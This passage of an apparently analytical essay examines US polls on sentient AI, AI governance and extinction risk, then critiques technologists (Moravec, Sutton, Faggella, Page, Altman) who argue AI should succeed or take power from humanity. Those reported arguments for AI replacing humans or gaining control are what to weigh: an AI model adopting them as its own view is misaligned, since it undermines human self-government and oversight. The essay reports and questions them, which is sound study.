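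People's reasons for thinking extinction is bad are just as mixed. In the 2026 research by Coleman and colleagues, the reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. An AI successor could preserve the progress, and a peaceful transition could avoid the pain. Whether a successor would satisfy the duty to future generations depends on whether people count AI systems among their descendants.

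Researchers could separate the two motives by adding a version of the good-future scenario in which everyone dies but AI systems go on to live equally good lives and keep human culture alive. If far fewer than 77% of British participants then found extinction uniquely bad, they would seem to think the successor makes up for much of the loss. A share close to 77% would be harder to interpret, because participants might be attached to humans or might doubt that an AI can have a good life. Caviola's list of publications includes later studies of extinction and of sentient AI, but no title suggests a study that adds an AI successor to Parfit's comparison.

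## A repeated US survey on living alongside sentient AI

People are unlikely to see happy AI lives as any compensation for the loss of humanity unless they think an AI's experiences matter morally. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, has asked US adults about this since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The survey is also the main evidence on coexistence, because it covers people's views on how to treat sentient AI and whether to build it, as well as how threatened they feel by AI in general.

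### Who took part and what they read

The institute has published results from three waves of the survey and from a supplement on the risks of AI:

| Survey | When | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| First wave | November–December 2021 | 1,232 |
| Second wave | Spring 2023 | 1,169 |
| Supplement on AI risks | Mid-2023 | 1,099 |
| Third wave | November–December 2024 | 1,099 |

The institute also ran a wave and a supplement in 2025 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*). It recruits people through online panels run by Ipsos and other firms and weights the results to match the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

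The survey told respondents that sentience is "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". It used "robots/AIs" to mean robots, computer programs that solve problems, and virtual copies of human brains, whether they exist now or only in the future, so one respondent could have been thinking of a chatbot and another of a copied brain.

People's answers probably depended on which kind of AI they imagined. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), which covers the 2021 and 2023 results, reports how much moral concern people thought they should show for eleven kinds of AI, on a scale from 1 to 5. Exact digital copies of human brains scored highest, at 3.43, followed by human-like companion robots at 3.34. Complex language algorithms scored 2.90 and video game characters 2.46.

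For most other items, respondents chose one of six answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or said they had no opinion. The institute leaves out people with no opinion, so the percentages below are the share of the remaining respondents who at least somewhat agreed.

### Concern for an AI that can suffer

In the 2023 wave, most respondents agreed with basic protections for sentient AI, but fewer than half supported the more demanding ones. In the supplement, a different sample responded to the same statements with the word "sentient" removed.

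| Statement | Sentient AIs | All AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Torturing them is wrong | 76.4% | 60.7% |
| They deserve to be treated with respect | 71.1% | 55.7% |
| Physically damaging them without their consent is wrong | 65.1% | 46.2% |
| I support welfare standards that protect their well-being | 57.5% | 42.9% |
| Reprogramming them without their consent is wrong | 45.2% | 29.7% |
| They deserve to be included in the moral circle | 44.6% | 36.2% |
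| I support granting them legal rights | 37.7% | 26.8% |

People seem to care more about an AI if it can suffer, but this comparison is less controlled than a vignette experiment. The supplement dealt mainly with the dangers of AI, so its respondents may have been less sympathetic when they reached these statements. The institute asked both samples the same question about banning the development of sentient AI, and support for a ban was 8 points higher in the supplement. The gaps on torture, respect and physical damage are about twice as large, so the surrounding questions probably don't fully explain them.

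Respondents to the supplement also gave their views on what humanity should do if a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, developed the capacity to suffer. About 68% agreed that we must avoid causing it unnecessary suffering, and 50% that we must respect its personhood. In the 2024 wave, 17% believed that sentient AI already existed, and another 38% were not sure.

Before the first wave, four researchers wrote down the range in which they expected most results to fall. They expected 7% to 20% of respondents to agree that the welfare of AIs is "one of the most important social issues in the world today", but 30% did. It is hard to believe that 30% of Americans rank the welfare of AIs alongside war and poverty. Some probably agreed because the statement sounded kind and agreeing required nothing of them.

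The supplement included one check on this tendency to agree. While 71.0% said they supported government regulation to slow AI development, 36.7% agreed with a statement that they opposed it. If everyone had answered consistently, only 29% would have agreed with the second statement. Averaging the two versions puts support for regulation at about 67%, 4 points below the direct question. Correcting for a bias of this size would still leave a large majority against torturing sentient AI, and would slightly lower support for legal rights. But the institute did not test reversed versions of the statements about sentient AI, where the bias could be larger.

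### Support for a ban on creating it

In the 2024 wave, 66% of respondents supported a global ban on developing sentient AI, up from 61.5% in 2023. When the institute asked people on a forecasting website to predict the 2021 result, their median guess was 24.4%, compared with an actual figure of 57.7%.

A ban might be less popular if respondents had other options. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, many who opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions would allow it once it was shown to be safe. The AIMS question included no such condition, and neither did a question in the 2023 supplement, where 62.9% supported banning artificial general intelligence "that is smarter than humans". Some supporters of a ban on sentient AI may likewise want it only until someone can guarantee that the AI would be safe or would not suffer.

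Survey results also depend on how participants are recruited. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared the 2024 wave with 1,510 US adults recruited at the same time through Prolific, the online pool that Rethink Priorities used for its poll. Support for the ban was 57% in the Prolific sample, lower than in the 2024 wave by three times the usual margin of error. The Prolific participants were more educated, more liberal, less religious and more used to AI, but these differences explained little of the gap in most attitudes, so weighting for them would not have removed it.

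Pauketat and colleagues treat the panel sample as the better guide because it matches the census on more traits. But people in both samples had signed up to take surveys, and neither sample was drawn at random from the population. The panel sample also scored higher on both concern for AI and fear of it, which could mean its members were more inclined to agree with whatever they read. True support for a ban could lie between the two figures or outside them.

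### Wanting to protect sentient AI and to prevent it

In the 2023 wave, 71.1% thought that sentient AIs deserve respect and 61.5% wanted to ban their development. These shares add up to about 133%, so roughly a third of respondents or more must have agreed with both statements. The figure is approximate because the people with no opinion differed somewhat between the two questions.

People can consistently hold both views, because the ban concerns whether sentient AI should exist and the statement about respect concerns what people would owe it if it did. Someone might oppose breeding flat-faced dogs out of concern for the dogs, which struggle to breathe, and still look after one that needs a home.

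Respondents had grounds for a similar worry about AI. When the institute asked them in 2023 to imagine a world with widespread sentient AI, they tended to expect that people would use it as a subject in scientific and medical research (an average of 3.46 on a scale from 1 to 5) and exploit it for labour (3.23). They were less inclined to expect cruelty (2.79). Not creating sentient AI would be one way to protect it from such treatment.

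Most supporters of a ban are probably not motivated mainly by concern for AI's welfare, though. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), the report on the supplement, found that people who were more cautious about developing AI tended to be less concerned about how humans treat it and more likely to see it as a threat. This pattern is consistent with fear of AI driving much of the support for a ban. If pity were the usual motive, we would expect the most sympathetic people to be the keenest on a ban.

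The answers on respect and on the ban can be negatively correlated even with an overlap of a third. If they had been unrelated, about 44% of respondents would have agreed with both. A negative correlation would lower that figure towards 33%, but could not lower it much further. Some respondents presumably want a ban for the AI's sake, others for humanity's, and some for both. The institute would have to ask people why they support a ban to find out how many are in each group.

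Answers about merging humans with machines also combine opposition with moral concern. In the 2023 wave, 67.8% supported a global ban on robot-human hybrids and 65.8% a ban on AI-enhanced humans, slightly more than would prevent sentient AI. *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that 59% of respondents to the supplement opposed uploading human minds to computers. Yet people felt more moral concern for digital copies of human brains than for any other kind of AI.

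One of the supplement's two questions on uploading began with arguments for and against it. The arguments for it were that uploaded people could live longer, free from biological disease, and use fewer resources, and the argument against was that they might no longer be truly human. Neither side included the possibility that the original person would die, so someone who accepted uploading may have assumed that they would survive it.

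### Extinction and control

In the supplement, 47.9% agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", and 57.2% agreed that "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems". These shares add up to about 105%, so at least about 5% must have agreed with both statements, even though they seem to conflict. These people may have thought that someone in full control of an AI could use it to destroy everyone else, or that humanity will be able to control AI but won't make the effort. Others may have agreed with both out of a habit of agreeing with survey statements.

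Like YouGov's question about extinction, this one set no time limit, so people could agree even if they thought extinction would come in a thousand years. The 47.9% also includes people who only somewhat agreed. The result therefore doesn't show that half of Americans expect AI to kill them or their children.

The 57.2% does not show general confidence either. When the supplement asked whether people trust the creators of an AI to control all its current and future versions, only 27% said yes, according to the institute's short summary, also titled *Public Opinion on AI Safety*. This question was stricter because it covered every version of the AI, and its total included people who were not sure. Still, many people who think humanity can control AI seem to doubt that the companies building it will control it. Only 23% trusted those companies to put safety over profits.

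### What changed after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the first two waves. From 2021 to 2023, the share who thought AI might harm them personally rose from 50.7% to 58.7%. The share who thought it might harm people in the US rose from 64.5% to 70.4%, and the share who thought it might harm future generations rose from 69.2% to 74.7%. Each wave has a margin of error of about 3 points, so a difference between two waves has a margin of about √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points. All three increases are larger than this, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them.

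Support for a ban on sentient AI rose by 3.8 points over the same period, which is within the margin of error. By 2024, the total rise since 2021 was about 8 points, so opinion probably did change, though not necessarily because of ChatGPT. The increase between 2023 and 2024 alone is too close to the margin of error to be strong evidence of a change.

Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, made 93 comparisons between the first two waves. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of these would look significant by chance even if nothing had changed. After correcting for this, they found nine significant changes, including the rise in perceived threat.

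It is less clear whether moral concern increased. Pauketat and colleagues found a significant rise for only one of the eleven kinds of AI, companion robots that resemble animals. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* analyses the same two waves with a different statistical model and reports significant rises for ten. Neither analysis found a significant change in support for welfare standards or legal rights. People may feel slightly more concern for particular kinds of AI without having become more willing to protect them by law.

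### Caring for AI and sharing power with it

Respondents were less likely to support protections that came closer to treating AI systems as equals. In 2023, 47.9% supported a ban on using sentient AI for labour without its consent, and 39.4% supported a "bill of rights" to protect its well-being. Both measures would limit what humans may do to an AI without giving it a say in how humans live.

The supplement also covered whether AIs should be subservient to humans. Pauketat and colleagues report that people generally favoured human control of AI, and that answers on subservience were not clearly related to concern for AI or perceptions of risk. So people who would protect an AI from cruelty seem about as likely as anyone else to want it to obey. Most societies treat animals similarly, punishing some cruelty to them but letting people own them and put them to work.

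Of all the items, legal rights come closest to giving AI systems a standing of their own. In 2023, 37.7% agreed with the statement supporting them, but it did not specify which rights. One supporter may have been thinking of protection from torture, and another of the right to own property or vote. The result is therefore not a reliable measure of how many Americans would accept AI systems as equals, let alone how many would let them replace humanity.

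## A 2026 US poll on a future run by AI

The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 US adults whether they would let AI systems govern, which the AIMS survey on how people should treat those systems does not cover. It also asked about other futures that AI companies present as success. Most respondents opposed AI rule, legal rights for AI and a world without work. The writer Ruxandra Teslo published the results in *Building an unpopular world* (28 November 2026).

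Teslo contrasts these hopeful scenarios with ones "where we all die" and concludes that Americans reject even AI "gone right". The poll is good evidence that handover is unpopular in the United States. It is weaker evidence about people's reasons, and it can't show how they feel about replacement, because none of the seven headline results is about humans ceasing to exist.

### The results on handover, coexistence and work

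Teslo describes the sample as representative of American adults. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points. In her summary, she paraphrases each question in a few words and leaves out the interview dates, weighting and sponsor, but she links to a file of the full results.

The weighting could affect the results. Blue Rose weighted its late-2025 poll on AI use to represent registered voters, who make up more than 70% of US citizens according to Epoch AI (2025). Adults who aren't registered may think differently about AI, so results weighted this way would not quite describe all adults.

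The table groups the results by subject. Its last column combines people who took the opposite view with people who were unsure.

| Subject | Position | Share who took it | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover | Humans should make all major decisions | 68% | 32% |
| Handover | An AI-run future is a negative prospect | 67% | 33% |
| Handover | Rejects living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% | 41% |
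| Coexistence | Opposes legal rights for AI | 72% | 28% |
| Coexistence | Wants no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% | 55% |
| Work | Opposes a world without work | 65% | 35% |
| Development | Would press a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% | 42% |

For a world without work, Teslo also splits the last column into the 20% who welcomed it and the 15% who were unsure. If the same share were unsure about living in a world run by superintelligent AI, about 26% were willing to live in one. The true figure could be well below that, because people have had more occasion to think about work than about superintelligence, so more of them may have been unsure.

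If everyone answered both handover questions, at least 9% of respondents wanted humans to make all major decisions but did not reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Some were presumably unsure. Others may see AI rule as worse but tolerable, like a government they voted against. A pollster who asks what people prefer will probably find more opposition to handover than one who asks what they would refuse.

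Opposition is even stronger when researchers name particular decisions. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten US adults would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on matters such as hiring, loans, college admission or parole. Respondents didn't have to imagine a superintelligence, and unfamiliarity with AI can't be the main reason for their opposition, because 72% had used at least one major AI tool. Some may doubt that today's AI is good enough, and a more capable system might change their minds.

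In the Blue Rose poll, 72% opposed legal rights for AI. That is close to the level of opposition in the AIMS supplement, which did not specify that the AI was sentient. Opposition was about 11 points lower in the main 2023 AIMS wave, which specified that it was. If Blue Rose's question didn't mention sentience, the 72% may overstate opposition to rights for an AI that can suffer.

The result on superintelligent agents is more compatible with coexistence. At least 14% of respondents rejected living under superintelligent AI without wanting to rule out its existence. They might be content to live beside such systems or might want to keep them as tools.

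Blue Rose's 45% is well above the 30% who chose "never" for superhuman AI in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll. Yet Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of US voters opposed companies building it. A voter could oppose companies building it but still trust a public laboratory to do so.

A country could automate every job and still hold elections, so whether people work is a separate question from who governs. Teslo connects the two through "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over the work that institutions now need them to do. A government that depends on its citizens' labour has a reason to listen to them. Teslo thinks most people sense the danger of losing this influence, even if they have no name for it.

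The 65% figure fits her explanation, but people might also oppose a world without work because they need the money or like their jobs. Their answers also depend heavily on how they imagined that world. Tao Lin, an Anthropic researcher whom Teslo quotes, expects nearly everyone to become permanently unemployable and reliant on government welfare, and a respondent who pictured that had good reason to object.

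In a separate survey, Blue Rose asked 12,000 Americans what they would want if robots and AI did almost all paid work. Bharat Ramamurti concludes in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that Americans think everyone should share broadly and equally in the gains from AI. Opposition to a world without work might therefore fall if respondents were told they would be guaranteed a fair share.

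### Polls on danger and control

Other pollsters asked about the dangers of AI in September and October 2026, when warnings from AI researchers and executives were in the news:

- Public First, for Politico: 17% of 2,064 US adults, interviewed online on 13–15 September, thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Another 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.
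- CBS News: Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, as CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September.
- Quinnipiac: In a national poll of US adults released on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- AP-NORC: About 8 in 10 US adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported on 8 October.

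The news may have raised these figures, but some comparisons with earlier in the year show little change. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. AP-NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 57% in a March report by Blue Rose Research (2026). But 15% of Blue Rose's respondents were unsure, while almost everyone in AP-NORC's poll chose one of three substantive answers. Excluding the unsure, Blue Rose's figure is 67% (57 out of 85), so the two polls don't suggest that people grew more worried about the pace.

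None of these results measures whether people would accept a peaceful succession. Fear that AI will destroy humanity combines a forecast with a dislike of violence, and either can change without the other. Suppose Carla thinks AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, and dreads it, but wouldn't think it terrible if people freely stopped having children and left kind, conscious AI systems to carry on. Dev thinks AI is harmless software and would be appalled by any future without humans. Public First would have counted Carla among the 17% and Dev among those who saw little risk, even though only Dev rejects peaceful succession.

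A high level of concern about extinction is compatible with any level of support for successionism. Someone who hopes that an admirable AI will one day take over from humanity can still worry that a careless company will first build one that kills everybody and creates nothing of value.

Many people who worry about AI don't seem to be thinking of AI replacing humanity. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. If a dictator used AI to build a deadly virus, humanity could die out without any AI system taking its place.

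AP-NORC's question about human control comes closer to asking about handover, but people can want control for two reasons. Some think an uncontrolled AI might hurt them. Others think people should govern themselves even if an AI would do it better. Proof that an AI was safe ought to satisfy only the first group. The same ambiguity affects Blue Rose's finding that 68% want humans to make all major decisions, and whether Teslo has interpreted the poll correctly depends largely on which reason respondents had.

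### Did respondents reject AI "gone right"?

Teslo's interpretation holds only if respondents pictured a future that goes well and disliked it anyway. A phrase such as "a world run by superintelligent AI" doesn't ensure that they pictured one. *Life 3.0*, by contrast, describes its "benevolent dictator" as having the approval of most people living under it. If Blue Rose's respondents read only a short label, they had to decide for themselves whether the AI was kind, competent or honest.

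Many respondents probably expected a world run by AI to go badly. On 22–25 January 2026, Blue Rose asked 8,559 people in online panels what would happen if AI became more intelligent than humans, and 69% expected it to be mostly harmful to people while 17% expected it to be mostly beneficial. A smaller share, 59%, later rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. The samples differed, but it is possible that everyone who rejected AI rule did so because they expected it to go badly.

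Even an explicit promise that the AI was benevolent might not have persuaded respondents, since people often disbelieve the premise of a hypothetical scenario. The promise would come from AI companies, and Quinnipiac found that 74% of those it polled had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies. Ron Theusch, a truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times story on the AP-NORC poll, brought up *The Terminator* when he talked about AI and said that people relate to it.

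Research on how the public thinks about AI suggests that Theusch is not unusual. The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* describes work by the FrameWorks Institute, which found that people think of AI as either "utopic progress or unavoidable apocalypse". If so, changing a few words in a question could change which of the two someone imagines. For example, "run by" may suggest a takeover, while "managed with the help of" would suggest better public services.

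The answers a poll offers can also affect its results, as with the stop button. Teslo presents the 58% who would press it as support for slowing down, but the button as she describes it would stop AI from advancing. When Quinnipiac gave people four options on the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. In Public First's poll, 48% favoured a pause, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% didn't know. Some of the people who would press Blue Rose's button might well have chosen a slowdown if offered one.

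In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, accuses Blue Rose of slanting its earlier work on AI. ITIF says the firm's March report led with the 69% who expected harm and buried a nearly even split between people optimistic (44%) and pessimistic (41%) about AI's future. It also criticises Blue Rose for testing a political advertisement that claimed AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years.

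The first complaint is about emphasis, which can mislead readers but can't change respondents' answers. The advertisement could have influenced people who saw it before answering other questions. Neither criticism concerns the November poll, so they give more reason to check its wording and question order than to dismiss its results. ITIF also calls the question about superintelligence a "science-fiction hypothetical", an objection that could be made about any question on AI succession. The contrast between the 44% and the 69% at least suggests that people who are hopeful about AI in general can still be wary of AI that surpasses them.

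Teslo's summary also understates how many people did not object. She writes that Americans "emphatically reject" these visions, but 41% of respondents did not reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Careless or joking answers could not explain a group that large, although many in it might have been unsure. To show how unpopular a world without work is, she compares the 20% who welcomed it with the 17% of voters who supported the killing of a health insurance executive. The comparison makes the idea sound like a fringe view, even though one in five adults would welcome it and another 15% were undecided.

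Some of Teslo's interpretation holds up despite these objections. Fear of a malfunctioning AI probably doesn't explain all the opposition to a world without work, because people can trust AI and still want a job. The 68% who want humans to make all major decisions probably include many who care about self-government for its own sake, though the poll didn't measure how many. Blue Rose could have estimated this by asking half the sample the same question about an AI that had governed well for decades and that people could vote out of office.

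Other writers disagree about whether such a future should appeal to people. The journalist Kelsey Piper thinks a world in which AI brings enormous wealth and nobody dies might still be unpleasant to live in. Richard Hanania disagrees with her in *Humans Were Never in Control*, a title that suggests he doubts people have much control to lose. He may be right about that, but people can still object to giving up whatever control they have, or think they have.

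AI companies may also not all regard AI rule as success. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called turning over governance to AI "a bad idea" during November's dispute among AI executives. Respondents who rejected a world run by superintelligent AI may therefore have agreed with Amodei, even though that world was supposedly his company's vision.

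Teslo's most serious argument is that if AI developers are right about both the danger and the outcome, they are asking the public to risk extinction for a future it doesn't want. She notes that Anthropic's head of alignment, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, has put the chance of human extinction above 10%.

But the seven headline results leave out much of what people might want from advanced AI, such as cures for diseases and longer lives. CBS News found Americans optimistic about scientific advances from AI even though they worried about jobs. Teslo allows for this by limiting her claim to the "socio-economic dimension" of AI companies' visions. A respondent could welcome cures discovered by AI and still reject a future run by it.

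## Technologists who say AI should succeed humanity

Most of the Americans Blue Rose polled want humans to make all major decisions. But since the 1980s, a few technologists have argued that AI should eventually replace humanity, or at least take over its position of power. They include the roboticist Hans Moravec, the computer scientist Richard Sutton and the market researcher Daniel Faggella. The three differ on what would make a successor acceptable, and much of what they defend is closer to humans handing over power to AI or coexisting with it than to AI replacing them.

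Critics and journalists often count Larry Page, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel among the technologists who say AI should succeed humanity. We know Page's view mainly from people who heard him argue in private. In their best-known remarks, the other three make a forecast, hope to merge with AI or express uncertainty, but none approves of a future without humans or their uploaded minds.

### Moravec's "mind children"

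Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, developed his view in two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). In a 1989 article that Truthdig quotes, he wrote that he "cheerfully concludes" that humanity has less than a hundred years left and offered ideas for speeding up its departure.

Moravec argues from evolution that competition between genes produced human minds, which now create machines that can improve much faster than genes can. He expects these machines to take charge of their own design and construction, after which they will no longer need the human society that produced them. He thinks of the machines as our offspring, so he doesn't regard this as a defeat. *Robot* calls them "ourselves in more potent form", a passage that *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes.

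Moravec also hopes for a gentle transition. In *Robot* he suggests that humans could arrange a comfortable retirement before they fade away, with tame superintelligences supporting them for a while. *Mind Children* describes how people could join the machines instead, with a robot surgeon copying a patient's brain into a computer layer by layer while the patient stays awake.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from comparing machines to children. Parents can accept their own deaths more easily because their children will outlive them, and many are glad when their children surpass them. But Moravec's future eventually has no human children. A mother who would be proud if her daughter surpassed her may feel quite differently about a robot replacing her daughter, so the comparison will mostly persuade people who already think a machine can be family.

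### Sutton's argument from inevitability

Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he has cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In a 2023 talk he said that succession to AI was inevitable and that "we should not resist succession, but embrace and prepare for it", as Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* reports. He set out his reasons more fully in September 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

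1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to AI-augmented humans. Even if all four steps of his argument are right, humans need not disappear, so the argument supports handing power to AI or merging with it rather than replacing humanity. The first step matters because a united humanity could decide to stop before the third.

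The fourth step is the most open to doubt. Sutton gave little support for it in the interview, and Patel, who agreed with all four steps, did not press him. Among people, the most intelligent rarely hold the most power. A defender of Sutton could answer that the gap between superintelligence and humans would be more like the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and that intelligence did give humans control over chimpanzees.

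Sutton thinks succession is inevitable, but he also gives reasons to welcome it. He says that understanding intelligence would complete a project people have pursued for thousands of years. He also takes "the point of view of the universe", in which stars formed from dust, planets formed around stars, and life arose on planets. He sees designed beings as the next great stage because designers can understand what they make and change it deliberately, whereas living things copy themselves without understanding how they work. He also thinks the current state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change.

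Patel objected that a feeling of kinship would not be enough. Nazis were human too, he said, and we would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. He wanted people to give AI good values, as parents try to raise honest children without planning their whole careers. Sutton questioned whether there are values that everyone can agree on. But he accepted that teaching general principles might help, and added that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

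It is unclear how succession can be both inevitable and voluntary. Perhaps people make free choices that add up to a result nobody chose. A language can die out this way, when each family decides to raise its children in a more useful one. If Sutton means something like this, his condition would rule out conquest but would not let people keep the old arrangement. Someone who refused augmentation could still end up in a world run by augmented people and AI systems.

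Sutton does not think most people would lose much control. He told Patel that most of humanity has no influence over nuclear weapons or nation states, and his episode of Faggella's podcast is titled *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. A single citizen does have almost no influence over a government, but citizens together can remove one, and handing control to AI could take that power away.

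Sutton had earlier said a good deal about AI and humans coexisting. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports on a 2023 discussion at the University of Toronto in which he suggested treating some AI systems more like citizens than tools. He thought it would be wrong to keep powerful AI systems as slaves, and that AI and humans could live together without sharing all their goals, as people already do. He did not want every system to have this freedom, and gave self-driving cars as an exception. When another panellist criticised equating intelligence with dominance, Sutton agreed and said he wanted to avoid dominance.

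Yet in the same discussion Sutton said that AI systems might eventually assert their place as our successors. In a comment from that year, quoted by Turing Post, he said he expected enhanced humans to come first and AIs after them. He may therefore see coexistence as a stage on the way to succession. The abstract of *The future of AI* (2026), a talk Sutton gave in February, both recommends "decentralized cooperation" between people and AI and calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe.

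Truthdig and Lovely's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* both quote Sutton as saying that AI "could displace us from existence", the harshest phrase that critics attribute to him. The wording probably comes from Moravec's *Robot*, where it leads into the passage about machines as our offspring. Sutton may well agree with it, but most of his own statements are about who will hold power and leave open whether any humans will remain.

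### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella founded Emerj, an AI market research firm, and hosts a podcast about what should come after humanity. He defines a worthy successor as a being beyond humanity, so capable and morally valuable that you would "gladly prefer" that it run the government in our place and decide the future of life. According to Truthdig, he considers creating such a being the only moral aim of advanced AI in the long run.

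He explained why at a symposium in New York in September 2025, which Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes. He suggested that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity carries it like a torch carries a flame, but may not be the best carrier. If AI could spread consciousness much further, and experience kinds of happiness and value that we can't imagine, he said, perhaps we should let it.

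Someone could accept that consciousness is precious, and even that AI would have more of it, without accepting that AI should succeed humanity. The argument assumes that only the amount of value matters, not who has it. Parents don't usually think they should give up their child's place in the world to a happier stranger. Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox report, makes a similar objection when she says that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us".

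Faggella's definition is a test for who should take over governing from humans, and a worthy successor could decide to keep humans around. But a being with the authority to determine the future path of life would also have the authority to end human life, and Faggella does not seem to want humans to stay as they are forever. He once wrote on Twitter that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth.

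Faggella believes that we should build an AI to replace us, but only a worthy one. He wants it to be conscious as well as more intelligent than us, and to keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value, which he calls autopoiesis. He has argued for international governance of AI because a race between companies or countries could produce a successor without these qualities.

### Where their conditions conflict

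If engineers built an AI that designed ever better successors and explored the galaxy but felt nothing, Faggella would have to count it as a disaster, since the flame would have gone out. So would Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants AI development to go as fast as possible. He has said he wants to preserve "the light of consciousness", whether or not that consciousness is human. Sutton's account of the stages of the universe depends on intelligence and design, so the unfeeling AI would seem to qualify as the next stage. He may assume that such an AI would be conscious, but he did not make consciousness a condition in the interview with Patel.

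They also mean different things by good values. When Faggella calls a successor morally valuable, he seems to mean that its existence and experiences would matter enormously. Such a being could feel great joy and still be cruel to others. Patel was asking about the AI's conduct, whether it would be honest and refuse to do harm. Moravec seems to count on the machines inheriting good values from us, because he expects them to come from us and resemble us. Sutton expects children to hold values that seem strange to their parents, and thinks we should accept some of the same strangeness from AI.

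Continued growth matters to all three, though only Faggella makes it an explicit test. A kind, conscious AI that was content to keep a small garden would disappoint him. Many members of the public might prefer that AI to one that set out to fill the galaxy, particularly if they worry about what would happen to humans.

Sutton gives the clearest condition about consent but does not say whose consent would be needed. Requiring everyone to agree would let one person stop the succession, while requiring only a majority would impose it on the minority, which Sutton says he wants to avoid. The Blue Rose results suggest that a vote on handover would currently fail in the United States. The comfortable retirement Moravec describes for humans would make the transition kinder but would not give them a choice about it.

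A researcher at a major AI company was cheerful about succession without setting any conditions on the transition. The researcher told Samuel that it would be fine if humans did not survive, because human writing had trained the AI systems and the human spirit would in some sense live on. This is a much weaker requirement than Faggella's, because any AI trained on human text would meet it, including one that was unconscious or had killed everybody.

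### What Larry Page is supposed to have said

Page, a co-founder of Google, may be the most frequently cited successionist, but the evidence for his view is second-hand. Max Tegmark heard him argue with Musk at a party in Napa Valley and described the conversation in *Life 3.0*. In Tegmark's account, Page held that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if we let digital minds be free. Truthdig quotes this as Page's argument without making clear that the wording is Tegmark's summary.

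Both Tegmark and Musk say that Page accused Musk of being a "speciesist", someone who treats other life forms as inferior because they belong to another species or run on silicon. Lovely's article reports that Page considered efforts to protect human consciousness "sentimental nonsense". That phrase seems to come from Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, where Isaacson uses it to describe Page's reaction. Isaacson places the argument at a birthday party in 2013, while Vox dates the accusation to 2015, so they may have argued more than once, or someone may have misremembered.

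Musk and Tegmark were not neutral witnesses. Musk fell out with Page over AI, helped found OpenAI as a rival to Google, and gave money to Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. But both report that Page made the accusation of speciesism, and Tegmark's description is not hostile, so Page quite likely said something of this kind.

It is much less clear that Page said humans should disappear. Tegmark's summary would also fit free digital minds living beside free humans. The accusation of speciesism does not settle the matter, because it criticises Musk's reason for preferring humans, and a person can make that criticism without wanting humans replaced, just as a vegetarian can call a meat-eater speciesist without wanting cows to replace people. On this evidence, Page probably approved of digital life spreading, and may not have minded if it replaced humans.

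### Altman, Musk and Thiel

Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, guessed in "The Merge" (2017) that humanity would either serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out how to merge successfully with AI. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system.) He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and wrote that it could take many forms, from electrodes in our brains to everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot.

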